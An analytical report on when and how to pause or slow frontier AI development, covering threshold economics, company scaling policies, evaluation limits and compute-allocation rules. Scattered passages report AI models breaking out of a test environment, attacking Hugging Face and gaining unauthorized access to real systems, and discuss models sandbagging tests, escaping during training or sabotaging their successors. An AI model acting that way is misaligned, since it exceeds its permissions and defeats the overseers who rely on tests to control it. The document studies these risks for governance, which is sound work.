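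### What economists have found about unknown thresholds

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) considers a planner who knows that some level of atmospheric pollution will set off a catastrophe, but not which level. A planner who ignored the catastrophe would steer toward a single best level of pollution from any starting point. When the threshold is unknown, there is a range of levels at which the best policy is to hold pollution steady by emitting only as much as nature removes.

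Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, explain that if the threshold is fixed, all the risk comes from moving into new territory, because neither standing still nor returning to a level already passed safely can cross it. There is a range of levels at which the planner does best to stay put, since going further is not worth the risk and going back is not worth the loss. If nothing happens along the way, the planner has no reason to revise the stopping point, because the original plan already allows for what each safe step reveals.

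This supports the hazard-rate rule, which also weighs each further step against the chance that it will cross the threshold. But the result requires that standing still is safe and that a crossing is apparent at once, and neither is guaranteed with AI. Models already in operation carry state hazard even if development stops. A hidden fault may also do no visible harm for months, so a company that has run a model without trouble may still have crossed the threshold. The calculation must therefore still include the chance of an earlier crossing, as it does under the quantile rule.

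An unknown threshold does not always justify caution. In *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010) analyzed how a manager should fish when the fishery might suddenly change for the worse.

| What the change does | Manager cannot affect its odds | Heavier fishing raises its odds |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes out the stock | Fish more | Could go either way |
| Makes the stock grow more slowly | No change | Fish less |

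If the fish will die whatever the manager does, saving them for later makes less sense. If lighter fishing also makes collapse less likely, that is an opposing reason to leave more fish in the water. Let λ be the hazard of collapse, λ′ the change in that hazard for each extra unit of fish (a negative number), G the yearly growth of the stock and r the discount rate. Caution is better only if −λ′ × G / (r + λ) is larger than λ, so leaving more fish has to reduce the hazard steeply enough. Caution is always right only when fishing affects the odds and the stock survives in a poorer state. Polasky and colleagues assume that profit is proportional to the catch, that the change happens only once, and that the manager learns nothing about the odds over time.

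An irreversible loss of control over AI looks more like the collapse of the stock than like slower growth, so this theory cannot settle the matter by itself. It does show that the choice of trigger depends heavily on whether a pause changes the odds. The two rules above assume that a halt always prevents the crossing. If a rival would soon cross the threshold anyway in four cases out of five, a halt avoids only a fifth of the expected loss. A loss of 100 months of progress then counts as 20 months, and the hazard-rate rule moves the halt from month 12.2 to month 18.2.

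### The 2023 case for a conditional pause

During the 2023 debate among effective altruists, one participant proposed a pause that would depend on test results, rather than a ban on every system more powerful than GPT-4. Regulators would require a developer to stop improving its AI once it reached a set level on standard tests, with room for error. The developer could continue only after showing that the feared harm would not occur. One possible trigger used tasks from ARC Evals (later METR) that tested whether an AI could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A developer might have to stop when its model could do 80 percent of the necessary subtasks with 80 percent reliability, or when it passed ten of the twelve tasks.

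The proposer made the usual point that researchers would have more powerful models to study, and also argued that clearer evidence of danger might persuade people to accept a longer pause. More people would support a rule against building something demonstrably dangerous than a ban on the next model, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The proposer admitted that this policy was harder to explain than a ban and easier to game. But the risk of pausing too late could be tiny if regulators chose an easy enough set of tasks as the trigger.

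Another participant agreed that pausing at the last probably safe moment made sense, but asked why that moment had not already come. This critic thought an AI reliable enough to be a general assistant might be only a small step from one that could run a company, so a model could go from harmless to dangerous with little warning. Even a trigger that worked might come too late, because better algorithms would soon let other developers reach the same level with less computing power. An unconditional pause would leave the largest possible margin. A third participant thought nobody could write a clear criterion for too much risk, and wanted a fixed limit until governments had an institution able to judge the risk.

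The proposer replied that the tests could fail only if an AI escaped during training or testing, or deliberately did badly without anyone noticing. Both seemed much harder for an AI than passing ten of the twelve tasks, so the chance of either happening first was negligible. Regulators could keep testing the strongest models during the pause and tighten the limits as algorithms improved. They could also pay several independent auditors based on how much ability each drew out of a model.

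Later work supports the critics' doubts about tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do or reliably forecast what later models will do. Experts consulted for the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold, and that without reliable methods, it is hard to tell when AI has exceeded one. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had first broken out of a closed test environment, so nobody can now assume that a frontier model will stay inside one. The proposer's prediction may still have been right, because those models were probably far more capable than the 2023 trigger would have allowed.

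The dispute is largely about how precise the tests must be. To pause at the last safe moment, evaluators must distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it. METR's 95 percent interval for the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which is nearly nine months of progress if time horizons double every four months. An error of that size might be tolerable if the trigger is set a year or more of progress below the threshold. A conditional pause is therefore reasonable if its margin is large, but then its supporters cannot also promise that researchers will get to study models just below the threshold.

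### Where the two rules are weak

People disagree enormously about how bad it is to halt too late or too early. Treating lateness as 99 times as bad as earliness, rather than 4 times, moves the halt from month 19 to month 10. If halting late instead causes a fixed loss, raising that loss from 20 to 1,000 months of progress moves the halt from month 18.2 to month 6.6. These shifts are small compared with the disagreement, so people with very different values might still agree on dates within a year of each other. This compromise fails for someone who thinks no amount of progress could make up for the loss. It also requires estimating the value of lost progress, which is hard.

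A stricter rule also relies more on the early tail of the forecast, where there is least evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the forecasters have misunderstood the problem and that AI is equally likely to reach the threshold at any time in the next 24 months. With a loss ratio of 4 to 1, this moves the quantile rule's trigger only from month 19 to month 17.5, but with a ratio of 19 to 1 it moves the trigger from month 14.1 to month 10. Under the hazard-rate rule, anyone who considers crossing the threshold worse than losing 240 months of progress should halt immediately, because the chance of crossing is already about 0.4 percent a month. A strict trigger therefore depends mostly on a guess about how often forecasts like these are badly wrong.

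The record of such forecasts is short, since METR had been making them for only about eight months when it made its projection in November 2025. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a forecaster gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and a median of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of 2026. METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early that year. The forecaster did not take that estimate literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. One such surprise is a reason not to trust a narrow tail, though it doesn't show how wide the tail should be.

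The rules also assume a definite threshold. In Gan's model, the hazard rises continuously throughout takeoff, and no level separates safe models from dangerous ones. A designer can define the threshold as the point where the hazard exceeds an acceptable level, but the date of crossing it then depends on how much hazard people will accept. At full speed, Gan's hazard passes 0.0492 a month, the ceiling he uses in his scenario, at month 13.1. By his formulas, it passes 0.01 at about month 6 and 0.1 at month 15, so a tenfold disagreement about acceptable hazard moves the threshold by about nine months, or half of takeoff.

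If risk rises gradually instead of jumping at a threshold, pausing slightly late is less disastrous, and smaller accidents may give some warning. But pausing no longer removes the danger. Tsur and Zemel find that when the odds of a catastrophe depend on the current level of a resource, and not on crossing a hidden threshold, there is no range of levels in which it is best to stay put. The same applies to an AI company that has paused, because its existing models remain dangerous.

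## How AI companies have set and used early triggers

AI companies began writing safety margins into their policies in 2023. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping terrorists make a biological weapon. It would also reach ASL-3 if it completed half of a set of self-replication tasks that Anthropic developed with advice from ARC Evals.

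### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic measured its margin in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in technique. It designed its warning tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. The company would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

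The buffer is larger than the testing interval so that a model cannot pass through it between two tests. In the worst case, a model is just below the trigger at one test and at almost four times the trigger level at the next. That still leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the danger level, so training can continue while evaluators finish their work.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year (an illustrative figure), crossing the whole buffer takes 9.3 months, and the final 1.5-fold increase takes 2.1 of those months. There is less time within a single training run. Suppose a run uses compute at a steady rate for three months and ends exactly at the danger level. It passes the trigger after half a month, which leaves two and a half months to cross the buffer, and the final 1.5-fold increase takes the last month.

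If a model reached the trigger and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and keep training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the old tests proved too cautious, it could write new ones and resume. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the security measures existed. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

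OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies. OpenAI rated models from low to critical risk in several areas. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and planned early-warning evaluations to show when a model might reach such a level before the next round of tests.

| Policy | Planned testing | Buffer | When development would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6-fold | A test triggers before the next level's security measures are ready |
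| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every 2-fold increase | No figure | A model still rates "critical" after safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6-fold increase, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate", no figure | Possibly, if a test triggers before protections are ready, though more precise tests could take the place of a halt |

Google DeepMind's testing interval was as large as Anthropic's entire buffer, so it would have needed a larger buffer for the same protection.

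### What the companies changed in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024. It kept the fourfold interval but tested for gains from fine-tuning every six months instead of every three, because the shorter cycle had led staff to run tests often instead of improving them. It replaced the fixed sixfold buffer with informal staff forecasts of whether a model might do better before the next round. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that promptly reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and stopping training remained a last resort.

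One change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. This builds a safety margin into the standard of proof. Nobody needs to know how far away the danger is, but the size of the margin depends on how much evidence the company demands from itself.

OpenAI simplified its framework in April 2025. A model with "High" capability would need adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one would also need them during development. OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had worked out the safeguards it needed. It could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided it announced the change publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

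In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promised regular tests but dropped the earlier version's testing intervals. It also warned that its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September, it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This closed part of an important gap, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

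### Safeguards added before anyone had shown the danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before, although it had not established that the model needed them. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for every earlier model, but it considered this result too close to its threshold to do so for Opus 4. It still lacked evidence on whether better plans on paper would let someone without training carry out an attack.

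Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Classifiers, smaller AI models that screen conversations, blocked help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In tests of an earlier version, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found that the classifiers raised the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic called the protections provisional and said it might withdraw them if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

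OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definite evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, used automated monitors to check conversations about biology, and could suspend the accounts of people who appeared to be seeking weapons. These safeguards were most likely to hinder biologists with legitimate questions.

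In both cases the company acted without waiting for proof and still released its product. These measures reduce state hazard, mainly from misuse and theft, but not the step hazard of training the next model. They also demand much less of a company than a pause would, so they are weak evidence that a company would halt development on equally uncertain grounds. Google DeepMind responded similarly that year when Gemini 2.5 Pro set off its early-warning alert for cyberattacks. The company thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on protections.

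Adding safeguards early helps only if they work. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A company that uses a trigger to add safeguards therefore needs to keep checking them, or it may think it has more protection than it does.

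### How version 3 ended the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of this structure. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each capability level with protections meant to keep risk acceptable, and that the company had committed to a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. An appendix makes some remaining commitments depend on what competitors do.

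Firstpost reported that Anthropic would no longer keep its promise to pause training or delay release if its safety measures did not keep up with a model's capabilities, and that the company blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic had foreseen loosening the rules in its 2023 policy, but the example it gave was an emergency in which a rogue state, or someone equally dangerous, was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition is a much weaker condition, and it already existed in 2023.

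Version 3 still has thresholds, including the twofold threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets this threshold as soon as it expects progress that fast, if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than more computing power. Counting expected progress lets the company act early. But no commitment like the old promise now requires it to stop when it crosses the threshold.

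Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, September 2026). They did so after their models had misbehaved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. So the clearest examples of companies slowing development for safety were responses to accidents, which is the situation an early trigger is supposed to prevent.

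### Whether tests can show that a margin is running out

The risk reports are now Anthropic's main public account of how much margin remains. The August 2026 report, which covered models that existed on 15 July, raised the estimated misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that part of the report in October.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than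 outsiders could tell.

If limited capability keeps the risk low, each stronger model reduces the safety margin. To measure the remaining margin, evaluators would need an upper limit on what the models can do, which they have trouble finding. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had also become too easy to distinguish stronger models.

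The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show how much depends on judgment. The company considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. If they did have it, the company thought its protections were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it listed included the possibilities that models had stronger hidden abilities than it believed, that abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models recognized tests more often than it thought. Any of these could make the remaining margin look larger than it is.

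Staff surveys have not filled the gap. Anthropic used one in its February report to argue that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

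Measuring the speed of progress avoids some of these problems, because evaluators don't need a test that no model can pass. But outsiders may measure it on the wrong models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated the overall pace of progress at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. That range extends above and below Anthropic's twofold threshold, so it was too wide to establish whether the company had crossed it.

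The reviews also come late. METR published its October review 97 days after the date the risk report covered, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, they grow about 1.8-fold in 97 days. Reviews on this schedule can show that a company's reasoning is weak, but they are too slow to serve as the alarm when the margin is only a few months.

The October review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Anthropic later gave METR much deeper access for the study of research speed, but said it had redacted evidence from that study to avoid helping other developers move faster.

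### Whether companies should be able to move their own triggers

The companies have a reasonable case for flexible triggers. A test written years in advance may measure the wrong thing, and a rigid rule could then stop useful work without improving safety. Flexibility also lets a company add protections before it has proof that they are needed, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. And if a careful company halts alone, less careful rivals may take the lead.

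Amodei adds that a company has more influence over the rest of the industry when its models are among the best. He defended the changes in version 3 as necessary flexibility in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He also argued there that Anthropic still makes sacrifices for safety, citing its strict biological safeguards and its support for state AI laws. These are real sacrifices, but a company that chooses them case by case has not committed to making the next one.

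Critics object that companies tend to change flexible triggers when following them becomes burdensome. About a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused the company of weakening the requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy then removed the promise to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises were worthless.

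As Anthropic's defenders point out, the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, including when other developers made no similar promises. But the 2023 text put its commitment to pause in bold type and described few exceptions. If the promise depended on what rivals did, Anthropic could have made that a condition from the start.

A company can revise a threshold without trying to evade it. Anthropic split its original threshold for automated AI research in two, and a more precise threshold can be harder to evade. It matters more whether a company changes the rule before or after it sees the result, and who has to approve the change. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. This gives some protection against a hasty decision by executives, but both bodies belong to the company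 that a pause would hurt.

That cost has also grown. Mowshowitz lists $500 billion in computing deals among the critic's complaints, though Amodei regards the deals as ordinary business. Such deals make it harder for the company to keep its 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. A policy designer can reasonably expect companies to add affordable safeguards early, but someone who does not lose money when development stops should decide whether to move the trigger for stopping it.

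## Slowing development by limiting compute and research tools

If a company relies on a single trigger to stop, it has to stop at the right time. A slowdown spreads the decision over a longer period, so regulators who start a few months late lose only part of its benefit. New models also keep arriving, so researchers can test their safety methods on each one and regulators can adjust the limit as they learn. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) adds that a country that halts may have to resume in a worse position, while one that chooses its speed can go faster whenever its security is good enough.

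A company that develops AI more slowly will still cross the threshold if nobody stops it, and it will spend longer at every capability level on the way, including the dangerous ones. Whether the extra time helps depends on which levels a rule prolongs.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed three rules that limit what companies do with their compute or their models. Inspectors could check compliance with these rules without estimating how dangerous a company is. The group's other proposal, a cap on monthly risk, would require such an estimate.

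### A pause with all compute serving customers

The simplest rule allows companies to use their compute only to run existing models for customers. They keep earning money but cannot train anything, and any compute that customers don't use must stand idle. The group sees this as a stopgap that the government could impose with little preparation.

A company could try to get around the rule through its customers. An outside firm might use the company's models to generate training data and sell it back, or the company might save customers' conversations to train on later. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from customers' use of their models. These rules would not stop companies from preparing training data before the pause for use afterward, or their staff from finding cheaper ways to run existing models. If penalties are harsh, staff interviews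 and whistleblower protections might be enough to catch cheating, but the group would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company.

This rule adds all its time at whatever capability level the company has reached when it stops, so it can be mistimed like any other pause. It also leaves safety researchers without compute of their own. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a 12-month pause of this kind, started at the best date, lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to 63 percent. If the company instead moves its research compute to safety, a well-timed pause lowers the risk to 20 percent. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety research during a pause, but doubts that a regulator could reliably distinguish it from research that makes models stronger.

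### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

Another of the group's rules sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for building stronger models, compared with 50 percent in Gan's full-speed scenario.

The group would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, to avoid arguments over what counts as safety research. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would then pay for all the work but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers may avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models and methods, because publishing the work would reveal them. The group would allow exceptions, such as code that shows how a model is built, and let researchers ask auditors for more. It would begin with a safety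 share of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the system worked.

Some leakage is still likely. The group's projection assumes that the compute set aside for safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research would. By Gan's equations, limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute would stretch takeoff from 18 months to 33 if nothing leaked. Leakage on the assumed scale would raise the effective share to 10 percent and shorten takeoff to 28 months, eliminating about a third of the delay.

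Members of the group developed the idea further in November. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed capping capability research at 15 percent of compute. They estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the steepest period of AI progress by about a year, which they thought would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. In the web version, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how auditors would check compliance. Each company would log every job its chips run, with details such as chip-hours, user, model and type of work. Dean and Larsen concede that companies determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, cheating could increase the compute used for capability research by about 40 percent under a 15 percent cap, and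 more than double it under a 5 percent cap.

Some evidence suggests that compute is the right thing to limit. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this estimate is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and counting that compute separately brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company cut the share of its compute used for research from 64 percent, the figure in Larsen and Dean's example, to 15 percent and kept the same research labor, the model implies that progress would fall by about half. The fall would be larger in practice because AIs doing research need compute too.

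### A minimum age for the models used in research

The AI Futures Project's alternative to minimum shares would let companies use an AI model for research and development only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train stronger models and sell access to them.

Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether that work counts as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with practice. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but a company could use any of these exemptions to disguise other work. A company could also run forbidden research on unmonitored computers. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on research inputs needs audited accounts of a company's compute, even when the limit does not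 mention compute.

The rule has an advantage over minimum shares because it delays by nine months any opportunity for a newly trained model to sabotage the research that produces its successor, or to give the successor its own goals. Outsiders will probably have used the model by then. The rule also imposes little burden if AI turns out not to speed up research much, so people who expect little speedup have less reason to object.

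### Where each rule adds time

Gan compares the rules at settings that use a full year of lead. Minimum shares limit capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and give 25 percent to safety. The age limit is 21 months, because a nine-month limit would delay the end of takeoff by only about 7.6 months in his equations. The table shows how many months the company spends in each quarter of the capability range. Gan published the totals, and the other figures are calculated from his equations.

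| Part of the capability range | Full speed | Research held to 7.7% of compute | Research models at least 21 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Whole takeoff | 18.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 |

The compute limit adds 12 months in total, more than nine of them in the first quarter and less than one in the upper half. Cutting the research share from 50 to 7.7 percent divides research compute by 6.5. Research speed in Gan's model is proportional to the square root of compute, so research becomes about 2.5 times slower. But the company's total compute doubles every six months, so after 16 months it has grown 6.5-fold, and the smaller share provides as much research compute as the larger one did at the start. A fixed percentage therefore becomes less effective just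 as capabilities begin to rise steeply, unless regulators keep lowering it.

The age limit adds nearly five months in the upper half. It slows research more when the newest model is much better than the one the company may use. If regulators imposed a nine-month limit in month 9 of a full-speed takeoff, research would slow by about a third. If they imposed it in month 17, research would slow by three quarters. The limit's effect grows as progress accelerates, so no one has to judge when to tighten it.

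### What happens if safety research achieves nothing

Extra time helps only if people learn something from it. Gan tests the extreme case, in which safety research yields no protection. Slowing down then leaves step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, because the company operates each model for longer. At full speed, H is 1.386, half of it from each source. Under the compute limit, step hazard still contributes 0.69, but state hazard rises from 0.69 to 0.94, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 points, from 75 to 80 percent. Under the age limit, state hazard rises to 1.81 and the probability rises by 16.8 points, to 92 percent. Both rules add a year, but the age limit puts much more of that year at levels where each month is very dangerous.

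A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff does better in this case, lowering the risk by 4.7 points. The company waits with a fairly safe model while its compute grows, then passes more quickly through the dangerous levels. The pause works only if it begins before about month 12.8 and climbing faster does not make each step more dangerous.

Gan's comparison is somewhat unfair to the age limit, because his step hazard doesn't depend on which model does the research. The rule's supporters expect older models to be less able to corrupt their successors, which would lower step hazard. But this wouldn't be enough to justify the rule if safety research were worthless, because even with no step hazard, a state hazard of 1.81 implies a risk of 84 percent. The company would also have to keep its newest models out of use, or at least restrict what they do.

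### What happens if safety research works

At the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's example, his minimum shares reduce risk by 58.6 points and his age limit reduces it by 6.8. This difference alone doesn't show that limiting compute is far better than limiting models, because the minimum shares also raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, while the age limit leaves it at 5. The next table separates the two effects. Gan published four of the figures, and the 47 and 29 percent are calculated from his equations.

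| Rule | Risk with 5% of compute for safety | Risk with 25% of compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 46% |
| Research held to 7.7% of compute | 47% | 16% |
| Research models at least 21 months old | 68% | 29% |

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, without a slowdown, lowers risk about as much as the slowdown alone. When Gan also limits how much service customers may lose, safety research that takes compute only from customers lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, within one point of the best rule he tried that also cut capability research. If Gan is right about how productive safety research is, a government that couldn't enforce a slowdown could still get much of the benefit by requiring more of that research.

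He also varies the assumptions about safety research across ten versions of the model, adjusting each rule so that it still uses a year of lead.

| Rule | Smallest effect on risk | Largest effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 15-point fall | 71-point fall |
| Pause with research compute moved to safety | 21-point fall | 68-point fall |
| Pause with all compute serving customers | 6-point fall | 17-point fall |
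| Age limit on research models | 12-point rise | 36-point fall |

The minimum shares lower risk in every version where safety research is at least a quarter as productive as Gan's fitted value, but they raise it to about 80 percent when productivity is a hundredth of that value. The age limit raises risk even at half the fitted value. It does best when safety research benefits from the growth in compute, or when the danger continues after takeoff, because what researchers learn late then protects more of the future. In all these versions, Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. The ranges therefore show how sensitive his model is and are not confidence intervals.

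### Whether a slowdown depends less on its start date

Gan starts his minimum shares at Automated Coder, so his results don't show what happens if regulators begin late, though his equations can be used to calculate this. The table compares the same shares with a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety.

| Rule starts in month | Risk with minimum shares | Risk with the pause |
|---|---|---|
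| 0 | 16% | 15% |
| 8 | 39% | 22% |
| 10 | 48% | 25% |
| 12 | 58% | 31% |
| 13 | 64% | 36% |
| 15 | 75% | 50% |
| 17 | 82% | 81% |

The slowdown avoids the sudden losses of a badly timed pause. If regulators plan to start it in month 10 and are equally likely to start two months early or late, the error adds less than one point to average risk. For a pause planned for month 15, the same error adds about eight points.

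But a generally late start weakens minimum shares much more than it weakens a pause. Waiting until month 10 reduces their effect by 31 points, compared with 10 for the pause, and by month 15 they have almost no effect. A slowdown adds time gradually, so it adds none while regulators wait. Shares that start in month 10 lengthen takeoff by about eight months instead of 12, and shares that start in month 15 lengthen it by less than four. Regulators who start late could set a stricter limit, but the stricter it is, the more it resembles a pause.

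A slowdown of this kind has to start early, though the exact date isn't critical. Starting early is easier with a weak limit than with a complete stop. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI aggressively today, but they all support testing a moderate version immediately.

### Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. In November 2026, Amodei listed five principles for legislation: a speed limit on RSI, risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and pacing the frontier. Pacing the frontier would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels unless safety and security improve to match.

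Amodei treats RSI as a spectrum. At one end, models write code to filter data or make calculations more efficient, as they have done at Anthropic for years. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may soon be able to, and that no company should allow it.

The proposal, which Lifland quotes in full, is a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", that a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models." This is the same kind of rule as the AI Futures Project's age limit, but its initial wait is at most a third as long. It does not cap research compute or require a company to stop training.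 Its effect would depend heavily on how "significantly greater" is defined, because a company might be able to improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the delay as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company can still use a new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company may lengthen both delays. The article attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competitors.

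Two estimates suggest that these measures would delay advanced AI only briefly. Lifland calculated how long they would delay AI that fully automates AI research, and later AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
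|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

A waiting period adds little delay because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland also assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, assumptions he considers generous. He expects the six-week pretraining delay to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, since other research continues in the meantime. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

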